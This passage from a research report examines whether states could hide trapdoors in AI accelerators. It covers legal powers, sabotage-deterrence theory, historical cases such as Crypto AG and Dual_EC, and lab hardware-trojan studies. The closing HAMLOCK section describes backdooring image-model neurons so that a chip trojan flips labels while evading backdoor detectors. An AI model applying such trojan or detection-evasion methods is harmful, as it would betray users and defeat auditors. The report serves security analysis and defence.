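China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Egan writes that companies have no meaningful way to refuse, although Huawei disputes that the law could force it to install backdoors. A 2021 regulation also requires companies to report newly discovered flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The state may therefore learn about a weakness before customers have a fix, without any engineer having to build a backdoor.

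American law is more specific about what the government can demand. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to make wiretaps possible, but it bars law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of equipment. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No public American statute expressly lets the government order a chip designer to hide access in a commercial product.

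But the US government has other ways to put pressure on a company. Intelligence agencies can serve secret orders on communications companies and forbid them to disclose the orders. The Commerce Department decides which chips Nvidia may export, which gives the company a reason to cooperate even with a request that no court could enforce. Bradford and colleagues describe a US executive branch that has broad national-security powers but whose policies can be obstructed by powerful business interests. An American chip company can therefore refuse a government request more easily than a Chinese one can, but a foreign customer cannot tell whether it has refused.

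### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that the threat of sabotage could stabilise the rivalry. If a state were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across all the areas that matter strategically, the paper expects that its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project. It expects that states would not try to race ahead because they would know this. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could include tampering with chip factories and making GPUs fail. The paper says that it is describing a dynamic that may soon exist and not calling for attacks.

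According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. A trapdoor could in principle help with both, by reporting on a training run and then spoiling it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique published by AI Frontiers, argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. That difficulty makes a trapdoor that reports on workloads more attractive to a state that believes in MAIM.

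However, secrecy undermines deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. It also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If a dangerous model eventually needs far fewer chips, a state could train it on a small stock that it has made itself or checked for trapdoors.

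Delaney's published reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang divides their argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

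Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development as proposed. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how much has to go right. The last claim is especially important for trapdoors, because if Washington escalated in response to a wave of chip failures, the sabotage would start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

Delaney also suggests that China could plant trojans in American training runs, or merely claim that it had, and so stop the United States from trusting its own models with military work. China could make the same bluff about hardware, where it might do more damage because replacing a data centre's components takes longer than rechecking a model. But the bluff would also frighten every other customer for Chinese components, which would be expensive for China because it exports so many of them.

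In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage a rival is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening sabotage is a way to preserve a balance of power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Hardware trapdoors make assurance difficult because neither government can easily prove that it hasn't tampered with its exports.

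### The buyer's threshold

A buyer has to decide without that proof. Suppose a foreign chip is worth 100 to the buyer and a domestic one 70, and a trapdoor would cost the buyer 400. If p is the chance that the foreign chip has a trapdoor, its expected value is 100 − 400p. The buyer should switch to the domestic chip when

100 − 400p < 70

which means when p is above 7.5 per cent. In general, the threshold is the foreign chip's advantage divided by the cost of a trapdoor.

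| Situation | Foreign chip | Domestic chip | Cost of a trapdoor | Buyer switches above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 70 | 400 | 7.5% |
| Better domestic chip | 100 | 90 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Weaker export version of the foreign chip | 80 | 70 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Buyer with little to lose | 100 | 70 | 50 | 60% |
| Military buyer | 100 | 70 | 4,000 | 0.75% |

As Chinese AI chips improve, Chinese buyers give up less by switching from American ones, so they can act on weaker suspicions. American export controls have a similar effect when they leave Nvidia with only a weaker chip to sell in China. A rumour of a trapdoor that would once have made no difference can now end a sale. Militaries are likely to switch long before ordinary companies do.

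Because the calculation depends on what the buyer believes, an honest supplier whose customers think a trapdoor is 10 per cent likely loses the same sales as a dishonest one under the same suspicion. Suspicion below the threshold still limits what the supplier can charge. At 5 per cent, the foreign chip is worth 80 to the buyer, so the maximum premium over the domestic chip's price falls from 30 to 10.

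A denial does little to help, because a supplier that had installed a trapdoor would deny it too. A test can help, but only as much as its ability to find trapdoors allows. Suppose the buyer starts at 10 per cent and runs a test that would catch half of all trapdoors. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

That is low enough to keep the buyer from switching when the domestic chip is worth 70, but not when it is worth 90. If the test would catch only one trapdoor in ten, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.1 per cent, and the buyer switches in both cases.

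A supplier state that cannot prove its restraint therefore gains little from it. Suspicion can also make the feared behaviour more likely, because sales the state has already lost no longer give it a reason to hold back. In the earlier break-even example, exposure would cost the state 200. If suspicion has already cost it 80 of that, only 120 is still at risk, and the break-even chance of exposure rises from 10 to about 17 per cent.

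Rival governments benefit even from false suspicions. An accusation against Nvidia helps Huawei sell accelerators in China, and one against Chinese optical companies helps their Western competitors. A buyer should therefore give an official accusation less weight when it comes without technical evidence, even if the accuser believes it.

### Countries that have to choose

Most governments have no domestic accelerator to use instead of an American or Chinese one. Suppose an American chip is worth 100 to a third country, a Chinese chip is worth 70, and a trapdoor in either would cause a loss of 400. The country should buy the American chip unless it thinks the probability of a trapdoor is more than 7.5 percentage points higher in that chip than in the Chinese one. If it distrusts both suppliers equally, it should buy the better chip.

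Huawei's success in telecommunications suggests that price and availability can outweigh years of warnings. Egan puts the company's share of the world's telecommunications equipment market, including its home market, at 30 per cent, despite an American campaign against it. Removing the equipment later is costly. BT, the British telecommunications company, expected to spend about $646 million over five years, and in late 2024 the US Congress authorised another $3 billion to help American carriers. Buyers could become similarly dependent on the suppliers of their data centres, which gives both the United States and China a reason to win those customers early.

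Washington has been offering chips to bring countries closer to it. Its May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates included plans for the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. But even close allies have called for AI computing that does not depend on the United States, after seeing Washington announce caps on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025, a plan it later dropped. China promises developing countries local data centres, but it has used trade to punish countries before. After the Nobel committee honoured a Chinese dissident in 2010, Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90 per cent to less than 30 per cent within three years.

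A country could buy from both the United States and China. If each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a trapdoor, the chance that both did would be only 0.25 per cent, so the country would be unlikely to lose all its computing power at once. But the chance that at least one did would be 9.75 per cent. Splitting purchases is therefore a better defence against a shutdown than against spying, unless the country keeps its secrets on one system.

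### Taiwan between the two

Taiwan has commercial ties to both sides. TSMC makes chips for American designers and, by one 2022 estimate that Bradford and colleagues cite, also made 70 per cent of the chips used in China. Taiwan's usefulness to both sides depends on their trust in its factories, so exposing a trapdoor would hurt Taiwan even if an American designer had put it there without TSMC's knowledge.

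A conflict over Taiwan would also make trapdoors more valuable. The economic historian Chris Miller, whom Bradford and colleagues quote, compares the effect of losing TSMC to the Great Depression. If its factories stopped, neither side could easily replace its most advanced accelerators. Shutting down the other side's chips through a trapdoor could then deprive it of computing power for years, rather than the few months it would in peacetime. FAS also fears that Beijing would threaten an embargo on its older chips in such a crisis to keep the United States from intervening.

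### What separation takes away

The American and Chinese governments are each trying to depend less on the other's technology, which also reduces the access each has to the other's systems. When a Huawei accelerator replaces an Nvidia one, Washington loses a place where it could have hidden a trapdoor, and Nvidia loses a customer for its firmware updates. Beijing loses a similar opportunity if American data centres replace their Chinese transceivers. American export controls therefore work against any American plan to spy through chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded President Trump to allow H20 sales by arguing that it was better to have China depend on American-designed chips than do without them. The same argument would appeal to an intelligence agency.

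Separation is unlikely to be complete. FAS considers it impossible to keep Chinese chips out of the American market entirely, because they arrive inside other products. Huawei's accelerators have relied on foreign silicon and memory. The remaining foreign parts would be fewer and easier to watch. But once the two sides share less equipment, each has less reason to fear that an attack on the other's machines will damage its own.

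The transition from full dependence to full separation could be more dangerous than either. In the timing model, access that may soon disappear is worth using for smaller stakes. So a state that expects its rival to replace the affected equipment soon has a reason to use a trapdoor in a dispute where it otherwise would not have.

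## What declassified and leaked records show

The models in the last two sections use invented numbers. Historical records supply some real ones, although almost none concern AI chips. States have been building hidden access into equipment since at least the 1940s. The best-documented cases are described in spy agencies' internal histories and in documents that leaked in 2013.

### Crypto AG

For almost half a century, governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by foreign intelligence services. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company in 1970. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller (2020) reconstructed the operation for the Washington Post from a 96-page CIA history and a BND oral history. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, later obtained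 the CIA history and accepted it as authentic in its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), although some of the history's details about Switzerland were wrong.

The arrangement began in 1951, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, in return for up to $700,000, according to the reprint of Miller's article in the Daily Herald. The move from mechanical gears to electronics then gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) a chance to do more. In 1967 Crypto AG launched the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Such a machine was meant to seem to scramble messages with an endless random sequence, but to repeat itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else.

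The rigged machines encrypted messages weakly, so the NSA only had to intercept what customers sent. The machines needed no covert channel and had no hidden transmitter or secret command for an inspector to find.

The CIA and the BND paid about $5.75 million for the company and split its profits every year. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. The victims paid for the trapdoor, so C in the break-even rule was below zero.

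Miller puts the number of countries that bought Crypto AG's machines at more than 120, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, put it at over sixty. Some of these countries got secure machines, so fewer had rigged ones. At times in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG's customers. But the Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, because they suspected its ties to the West. Through the machines, American spies could learn about them only from other countries' messages. A trapdoor in AI chips could likewise work best against countries other than the supplier's main rival.

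Keeping the secret from the company's own engineers was difficult. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic. An engineer named Peter Frutiger had apparently fixed the machines in Damascus without permission, and the chief executive fired him. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. The algorithm went into 50 machines before managers noticed, and the company sold those machines to banks. Many of the staff who became suspicious thought the German government was behind the restrictions, and such suspicions could last for years without proof.

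Customers also had clues. In 1986 President Reagan described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin so precisely that other governments could tell the United States had decoded them. Iran, which used the same machines, arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the operation. Several countries then suspended or cancelled their contracts, but the CIA's historians wrote that Iran soon started buying again.

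The BND decided that the risk of exposure was too great and left the operation. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA became sole owner of the company in June 1994 and continued the operation until it sold off the assets in 2018. When the full story came out two years later, customers could not boycott the company because it no longer existed. The CIA faced very few consequences, but Switzerland suspended the general export licences of the successor companies, a decision the GPDel thought unjustified.

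Other states had also learned to use the weakness, which shows that a supplier state that weakens a product may not be the only one to benefit. In 1993, Swiss intelligence found out who owned the company and set out to break the weak machines itself, later with American consent. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the rigged algorithms, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

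The GPDel also cites a 2007 fact sheet, which stated that many makers of encryption devices deliberately built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the intelligence services of the United States and some of its allies were behind this. The fact sheet is rare official evidence that the practice was common, but it doesn't give the number of makers involved. One other maker has since come to light, a second Swiss company called Omnisec. Electrospaces recounts a Swiss broadcaster's finding that Omnisec sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies and to the bank UBS.

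### The typewriters in Moscow

From 1976 to 1984 Soviet intelligence could read documents at the American embassy in Moscow as the staff typed them. *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history (Maneki, 2012), describes how Soviet agents replaced a metal bar inside IBM electric typewriters with one that contained sensors and a small radio transmitter. Each character moved a different combination of the typewriter's arms, which now had magnets in their tips. The sensors detected the movement, and the transmitter sent the data to a listening post in short bursts.

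The NSA found 16 of these implants, 13 in the embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad. Soviet agents had most likely installed them while the typewriters were in customs, an early case of interdiction. A skilled technician could install one in about half an hour.

American inspectors had missed the implants for years. In 1978 a technician X-rayed only the typewriters' electrical parts because he assumed a bug would draw its power there, but the implants of that time ran on batteries. The Soviets could also switch the implants off by remote control when inspectors were nearby. In the testing games described earlier, the manufacturer cannot react to a test this way.

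The discovery began when an ally, which Crypto Museum identifies as France, warned that it had found a similar device in its own embassy equipment. The NSA then launched Project GUNMAN. In 1984 it replaced almost all the electronic equipment in the embassy, flew about 11 tons of material home and compared X-rays of each item with images of clean ones. About 25 people worked on the search, using 10,000 sheets of X-ray film. On 23 July a technician, who later said he had been lucky, noticed an extra coil in a power switch.

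CBS News made the story public in March 1985. The Soviet Union lost its access, and NSA engineers were able to study five generations of its design. The Soviet Union lost no customers, since IBM had made the typewriters. The Americans could not determine how valuable the access had been, because the State Department routinely destroyed records of who had used which machine.

### Doctored technology for Soviet buyers

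In 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer with the code name Farewell, who had handed over 4,000 documents on Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology. The documents showed what the KGB still wanted to acquire. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss writes that in January 1982, when he worked for the National Security Council, he proposed to the director of the CIA that American agencies let the KGB have the items it wanted, but in altered versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later.

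Weiss writes that American companies helped prepare the goods. He says that altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also writes that the Soviets never detected the programme. But he designed it himself, and he does not say how many chips were altered, what was wrong with them or what damage they did.

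Weiss thought the operation would succeed even if the KGB found out, because its officers would then distrust everything else they had collected. The buyers could also hardly complain to the supplier, since they were obtaining the goods secretly and against American rules. Owners of smuggled AI accelerators are in a similar position today.

The best-known claim about the programme is also the least certain. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the CIA had planted faulty software in a Soviet pipeline's control system, causing a huge explosion in the summer of 1982. Weiss mentions turbines on a pipeline but no software or explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region where the explosion would probably have happened, told a reporter that Reed must have meant a blast near Tobolsk that April, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran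 Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. A government commission had blamed the Tobolsk blast on poor construction.

Pchelintsev had reasons to deny American sabotage, but the dates support his account. If the blast was in April, the CIA would have had only about three months after Weiss's proposal to prepare the software, get it to the KGB and wait for Soviet engineers to install it. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, reports finding no US government records of the explosion. In *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier leaves open whether there was an explosion at all. The doctored goods are therefore much better supported than the pipeline story, although most of the evidence for them comes from the people who ran the programme.

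### Intercepted parcels and a spy catalogue

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Some described interdiction, in which the agency's hacking unit could divert a computer being delivered to a target to a secret workshop called a load station. Staff there carefully opened the package, installed malware or extra hardware, and sent it on, according to a passage from the German magazine Der Spiegel in Techdirt's *Leaked Documents Show NSA Compromising Computer Hardware And Communication Technology*. The CIA and the FBI took part, according to a report quoted in Statewatch's *Inside TAO*.

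In a 2010 newsletter, an NSA manager described a case in which an implant contacted the agency several months after delivery and gave it a way into the target's network. A photograph that came out in 2014 showed agency staff opening a box from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive then complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses for customers worried about NSA tampering.

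Der Spiegel also obtained a catalogue of the agency's tools, a top-secret document of about 50 pages according to The Register (2013). The magazine did not name its source, who may not have been Snowden. The tools included monitor cables that recorded what was on the screen and USB sticks with hidden radio transmitters, the Associated Press (2013) reported. Other tools attacked the firmware of hard drives, firewalls and routers. Security Affairs lists Western Digital, Seagate, Samsung, Juniper, Cisco, Dell and China's Huawei among the companies whose products the NSA could compromise, and gives a price of $20,000 for a bug disguised as a USB plug.

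Some of the tools could be installed over the internet, while others required intercepting the equipment in transit. Der Spiegel's *Shopping for Spy Gear* found nothing to suggest that the manufacturers had helped or known. An intelligence agency can therefore put a trapdoor in a product without any authority over its manufacturer, and the manufacturer's honest denial does not rule one out.

### The SIGINT Enabling budget

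Another Snowden document described the NSA's SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling Project, which worked with American and foreign technology companies to make their products easier to spy on. The agency requested $254.9 million for 2013 to fund it. The project's stated aims included putting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing technical standards.

One of the NSA's goals for that year was to finish "enabling" certain encryption chips used in equipment that protects company networks and web traffic. Little else in the leaked records comes as close to AI chips. The New York Times, which published part of the budget in September 2013, withheld the names of the chips. It reported that the agency had got into some encryption chips either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting security flaws. Only an inserted backdoor would be a hardware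 trapdoor, and the published pages do not show which method the NSA used on which chip.

The newspaper also reported, citing a person familiar with the request, that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into hardware before shipping it to a foreign intelligence target. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but a state could also use the method it describes on AI servers.

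### A standard with a possible secret key

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a way of generating them called Dual_EC. The NSA had promoted it after the government's open attempt to secure access, the Clipper chip, had failed. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which appear in the standard. It keeps a secret number, s, and at each step produces

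output = x(sQ)

next secret number = x(sP)

where x( ) means the point's first coordinate. Someone who sees the output should not be able to work out s, or any later number. But suppose that whoever chose the points did so in a way that revealed a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. The standard drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and check each against the next output. Without d, the same calculation is far too slow to be practical.

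In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that anyone who knew a secret number relating two constants in the random number generator Dual_EC could predict its output. They could not show that anyone had this number, and nobody has published it since. In 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew Dual_EC the next year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. The affair damaged cryptographers' trust in NIST and led to an outside review of how it sets standards.

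Juniper Networks, an American equipment maker, added Dual_EC to the firmware of its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, using its own Q. A second generator was supposed to scramble the output further, but a programming error bypassed it. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced Q with another value. If they knew the matching d, they could decrypt the private network traffic of any customer who installed the new firmware. Juniper discovered the change in a code review in December 2015.

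Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had included Dual_EC because the Pentagon, a customer, wanted it, and that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had changed Q. No court or government has published the evidence for that attribution, but the technical analysis leaves little doubt that the intruders took over an existing trapdoor by replacing that one number. Washington would face the same danger if it put a trapdoor into accelerators that American companies also use.

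### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. In November, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

Israeli intelligence had used front companies to sell the pagers under the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo. Hezbollah bought about 5,000 of them. Each had explosive hidden in its battery and detonated in response to a message. According to Reuters, Hezbollah put the pagers through airport-style security scanners, which raised no alarm. The walkie-talkies were part of an older operation that began in about 2015. Former Israeli agents told CBS that Hezbollah had bought more than 16,000 of them.

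American and Israeli officials told Axios that Israel had planned to save the pagers for a full-scale war but used them early because it feared that Hezbollah was about to find the explosives. The timing model predicts early use when access is likely to disappear.

The operation also shows the consequences of a state putting a destructive payload into ordinary goods. Some of the pagers exploded in shops and homes, and UN human rights experts condemned the attack as a violation of international law. Israel lost little trade because the pagers carried Gold Apollo's brand, not an Israeli company's. Gold Apollo had to explain that it had only licensed the brand.

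### Chinese and Russian operations

The bugging of typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow is the only Soviet, Russian or Chinese hardware operation as well documented as Crypto AG. Public evidence of recent operations comes from victims, security companies and American prosecutors, and mostly concerns tampered software.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. About 18,000 customers received it, but the spies broke into only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. In 2017 Russian military intelligence used updates to a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malware that did roughly $10 billion of damage around the world, including in Russia.

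The closest Chinese case to a malicious signed update came in 2018, when hackers distributed malware through the update service of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS, with the company's digital signature. Kaspersky, the Russian security company that found the malware, estimated that it might have reached a million computers, though it was designed to attack only about 600 particular machines. Researchers linked the hackers to China, but nobody has published orders from a Chinese agency.

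In 2024 someone leaked several hundred files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the police and intelligence services. Its products included a device for attacking Wi-Fi networks that could pass for a portable battery. The device resembles some gadgets in the NSA catalogue, but a spy would have to carry it to the target. The files contained no evidence of altered chips or intercepted shipments. Government records don't support the better-known accusations of Chinese hardware tampering either, such as the Supermicro story.

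The NSA broke into Huawei's network to look for links to the Chinese military and to learn how to spy through the company's equipment, according to documents that the New York Times and Der Spiegel described in 2014. Neither publication reported that the agency had found proof of a Chinese trapdoor.

### How the operations got in

| Operation | State | Point of entry | What changed | Known scale | How it came out |
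|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | United States, West Germany | Company ownership | Encryption algorithm | Over 60 or over 120 buyer countries | Leaked histories |
| GUNMAN | Soviet Union | Shipping | Typewriter parts | 16 typewriters | Ally's warning and X-rays |
| Farewell | United States | Sales to KGB buyers | Chips, turbines, plans | Unknown | Officials' own accounts |
| NSA interdiction | United States | Shipping | Firmware, added parts | Unknown | Leak |
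| SIGINT Enabling | United States | Company cooperation, standards | Encryption products, including chips | Unknown | Leak |
| Dual_EC | United States | Technical standard | Choice of two points | Unknown | Researchers, then a leak |
| Juniper | China, according to Bloomberg | Break-in at the maker | One number in firmware | Unknown | Company's code review |
| Pagers | Israel | Front companies | Batteries | About 5,000 pagers | The attack itself |

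None of these eight cases includes a chip that outsiders have examined and found to contain malicious circuits. Two of them, Farewell and SIGINT Enabling, may have involved chips with such circuits. The evidence for Farewell is one sentence by the man who proposed the operation, and the evidence for SIGINT Enabling is a budget goal that the NSA could also have met by exploiting ordinary flaws. The H-460 is a borderline case because the NSA designed a weak algorithm into the machine's electronics from the start rather than altering a sound chip.

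The other operations used easier methods. An agency could choose a parcel after it knew who had ordered it, and could replace firmware if a target changed its defences. This supports the earlier argument that a state rarely needs a trojan in silicon. The same methods would work on AI accelerators.

Exposure harmed the states less than is assumed in the break-even examples. The CIA ran Crypto AG for decades after the first suspicions, and the United States faced complaints but no lasting boycott over interdiction. But encryption machines and routers had many other suppliers, and no country's economy depended on Crypto AG. A trapdoor in Nvidia's accelerators would affect a much larger industry and could lead to a much stronger reaction.

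### What the budgets and counts measure

The $254.9 million budget for SIGINT Enabling shows that the NSA treated weakening products as a regular programme. It does not show how many products the agency weakened, because the money also paid for open cooperation with companies. A large budget also does not mean better access. Crypto AG was bought in 1970 for $5.75 million, which is roughly $50 million today and about a fifth of SIGINT Enabling's budget for one year. That purchase gave the NSA a large share of the foreign messages it could read.

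The largest published count of NSA implants comes from the Washington Post, which reported in 2013 that a programme called GENIE expected to control at least 85,000 by the end of that year. The agency also uses the word "implant" for malicious software, and most of these were probably software. In 2011 GENIE made full use of only 8,448 of its 68,975 infected machines, about 12 per cent. The agency may have been keeping the rest for a crisis, or it may not have had enough staff to use them.

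The catalogue gives prices but no sales figures. An item in it proves that the NSA had developed a tool or was offering one, but not whether or how often the agency used it. A count of buyers can be just as misleading. Nigeria bought a large shipment of Crypto AG machines, and two years later a company representative found them in a warehouse, still in their original packaging.

### Why the archives are lopsided

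Five of the eight cases are wholly or partly American, partly because the United States had unusual power over technology companies and partly because its secrets leaked. One contractor revealed much of what the public knows about NSA interdiction. No comparable leak has come from China's Ministry of State Security or Russia's intelligence services, where a leaker would face greater danger and have no free press at home.

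States also tend to disclose operations against them more readily than their own. The NSA published a history of the Soviet typewriter bugs, but the CIA's history of Crypto AG reached the public only through a leak. When someone requested CIA documents on the company, the agency would neither confirm nor deny having any, according to The Black Vault's *Crypto AG*. The intercepted messages remain secret, as ExposeFacts' *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* notes, so historians cannot check how useful they were. Between 2011 and 2014, Swiss intelligence broke the rules by destroying correspondence with foreign services.

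The surviving accounts often come from people with a reason to praise the operations they describe. The CIA's historians called Crypto AG the intelligence coup of the century, and Weiss called his own programme a great success. A trapdoor that never worked, or cost more than it was worth, is less likely to have an official history.

A difference in secrecy can greatly distort the count of known cases. Suppose American and Chinese agencies have each run 20 hardware operations. If each American operation has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the expected number of known American cases is two. If each Chinese operation has a 1 per cent chance, there is about an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) that none is known. An observer would probably conclude that only the United States runs such operations, although both countries had run the same number.

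The same reasoning applies to AI accelerators. Suppose someone thinks there have been either 20 such operations or none, and that both are equally likely. If each operation had a 1 per cent chance of coming to light by now, the lack of any known case should lower the probability of the 20 operations only from 50 to about 45 per cent. There has also been less time for a case to emerge. The full story of Crypto AG took 50 years to come out, and data centres have been buying AI accelerators in large numbers for only about ten.

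## Laboratory tests of hiding and finding malicious circuits

The archives contain no confirmed case of a hardware trojan, so most public knowledge of these circuits comes from researchers who hide them in their own chips or designs and then try to find them.

### Early trojans in ordinary processors

For *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues altered the open-source Leon3 processor and ran it on a development board with the Linux operating system. IBM researchers had earlier simulated a trojan of 406 gates, the basic units of digital logic, but it could leak only one kind of encryption key. King and colleagues wanted circuitry that could support many attacks, so they gave the processor a hidden mode in which it ran instructions that no software on the machine could see. To use it, the attacker sent a network packet that the operating system would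 check and then discard. During that check, the processor recognised a signal in the packet and loaded the attacker's program from it. The program let the attacker use a fixed password to log in to any account.

This backdoor needed 1,341 extra gates, and the hidden mode increased the processor's logic by 0.08 per cent. A simpler trojan, which let any program read protected memory, added 0.05 per cent. A basic gate uses about four transistors, so the login backdoor would make up about one in 39 million transistors on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

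With this design, a supplier state also has less need to choose the payload years before a crisis, because it can load a new program later if it can get a packet to the machine. The hidden mode did leave a trace, because it reserved part of the processor's fast on-chip memory, which slightly changed how quickly other programs ran.

An attacker can also alter a chip without adding transistors or wires. Factories make transistors by adding small amounts of other elements to silicon, a step called doping. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the doping of transistors already in a design. The wiring stayed the same, so an altered chip would look normal under a microscope, even next to an unaltered one.

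One target in Becker (2013) was a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator's 128-bit output should have 2¹²⁸ possible values. The trojan held most of the internal bits constant, and the attacker chose how many still varied. In the paper's example, 32 bits varied, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer that tries a billion a second would get through them in under five seconds.

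The output still looked random because the generator encrypts its internal bits before releasing them. It passed NIST's standard statistical tests, and the trojan passed the generator's built-in self-test, according to the researchers' account in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. The generator allows no other functional test because further access could help an attacker read its secrets, but this restriction also helped protect the trojan from detection.

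Some electron microscope techniques can show doping changes, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts that using these techniques across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

In 2016 Yang and colleagues presented A2, a trojan with an analog trigger. The trigger is a tiny capacitor, whereas a digital trigger might use a fair number of gates to count events. The capacitor collects a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches on or off, but in normal use the charge leaks away faster than it builds up. A program written to switch the wire over and over fills the capacitor, which then flips a bit that controls the program's privileges. Design tools that simulate only ones and zeros do not represent this build-up. Yang's team had a factory make working chips with the trojan inside.

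*T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against A2 by surrounding the most sensitive wires with guard wires at the design stage. A foundry could then attach a malicious circuit to a sensitive wire only by disturbing the guards, so an inspector would know where to look.

Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert trojans. The experts could exploit some weaknesses in even the highly optimised layouts. Nobody manufactured these layouts, but the contest used a process much closer to that of a current AI accelerator than most trojan research does.

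### Attacks split between a model and a chip

A trojan that alters an AI model's answers has to detect when to act, and detecting a particular object in a picture would take a lot of circuitry. *HAMLOCK* avoids this by using the model itself to detect the trigger, which in the experiments was a square three pixels wide. The attacker edits one to three of the model's neurons so that they respond unusually strongly to the trigger. The edited model still labels the picture correctly on a clean chip. On the altered chip, a small circuit checks those neurons and, if their values are high enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen label.

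The researchers tried this on four standard image collections, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. With the trojan active, 93 to 100 per cent of the pictures with the square got the wrong label, compared with at most 0.6 per cent without the trojan. Two well-known tools for finding backdoors caught none of the edited models. The edits reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than three percentage points.

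The hardware figures are estimates from design software for a 45-nanometre process. The trojan added at most 0.1 per cent to the accelerator's area and usually less than 0.05 per cent to its power, though it added 3.4 per cent to the power of one unusually compact accelerator. The researchers judged hardware tests impractical against the attack and ran none, so their claim that the trojan is undetectable is untested. A 3.4 per cent increase in power might well be measurable. The study covers custom chips for "edge" devices, such as cars and sensors that run a model themselves, and excludes commercial GPUs.

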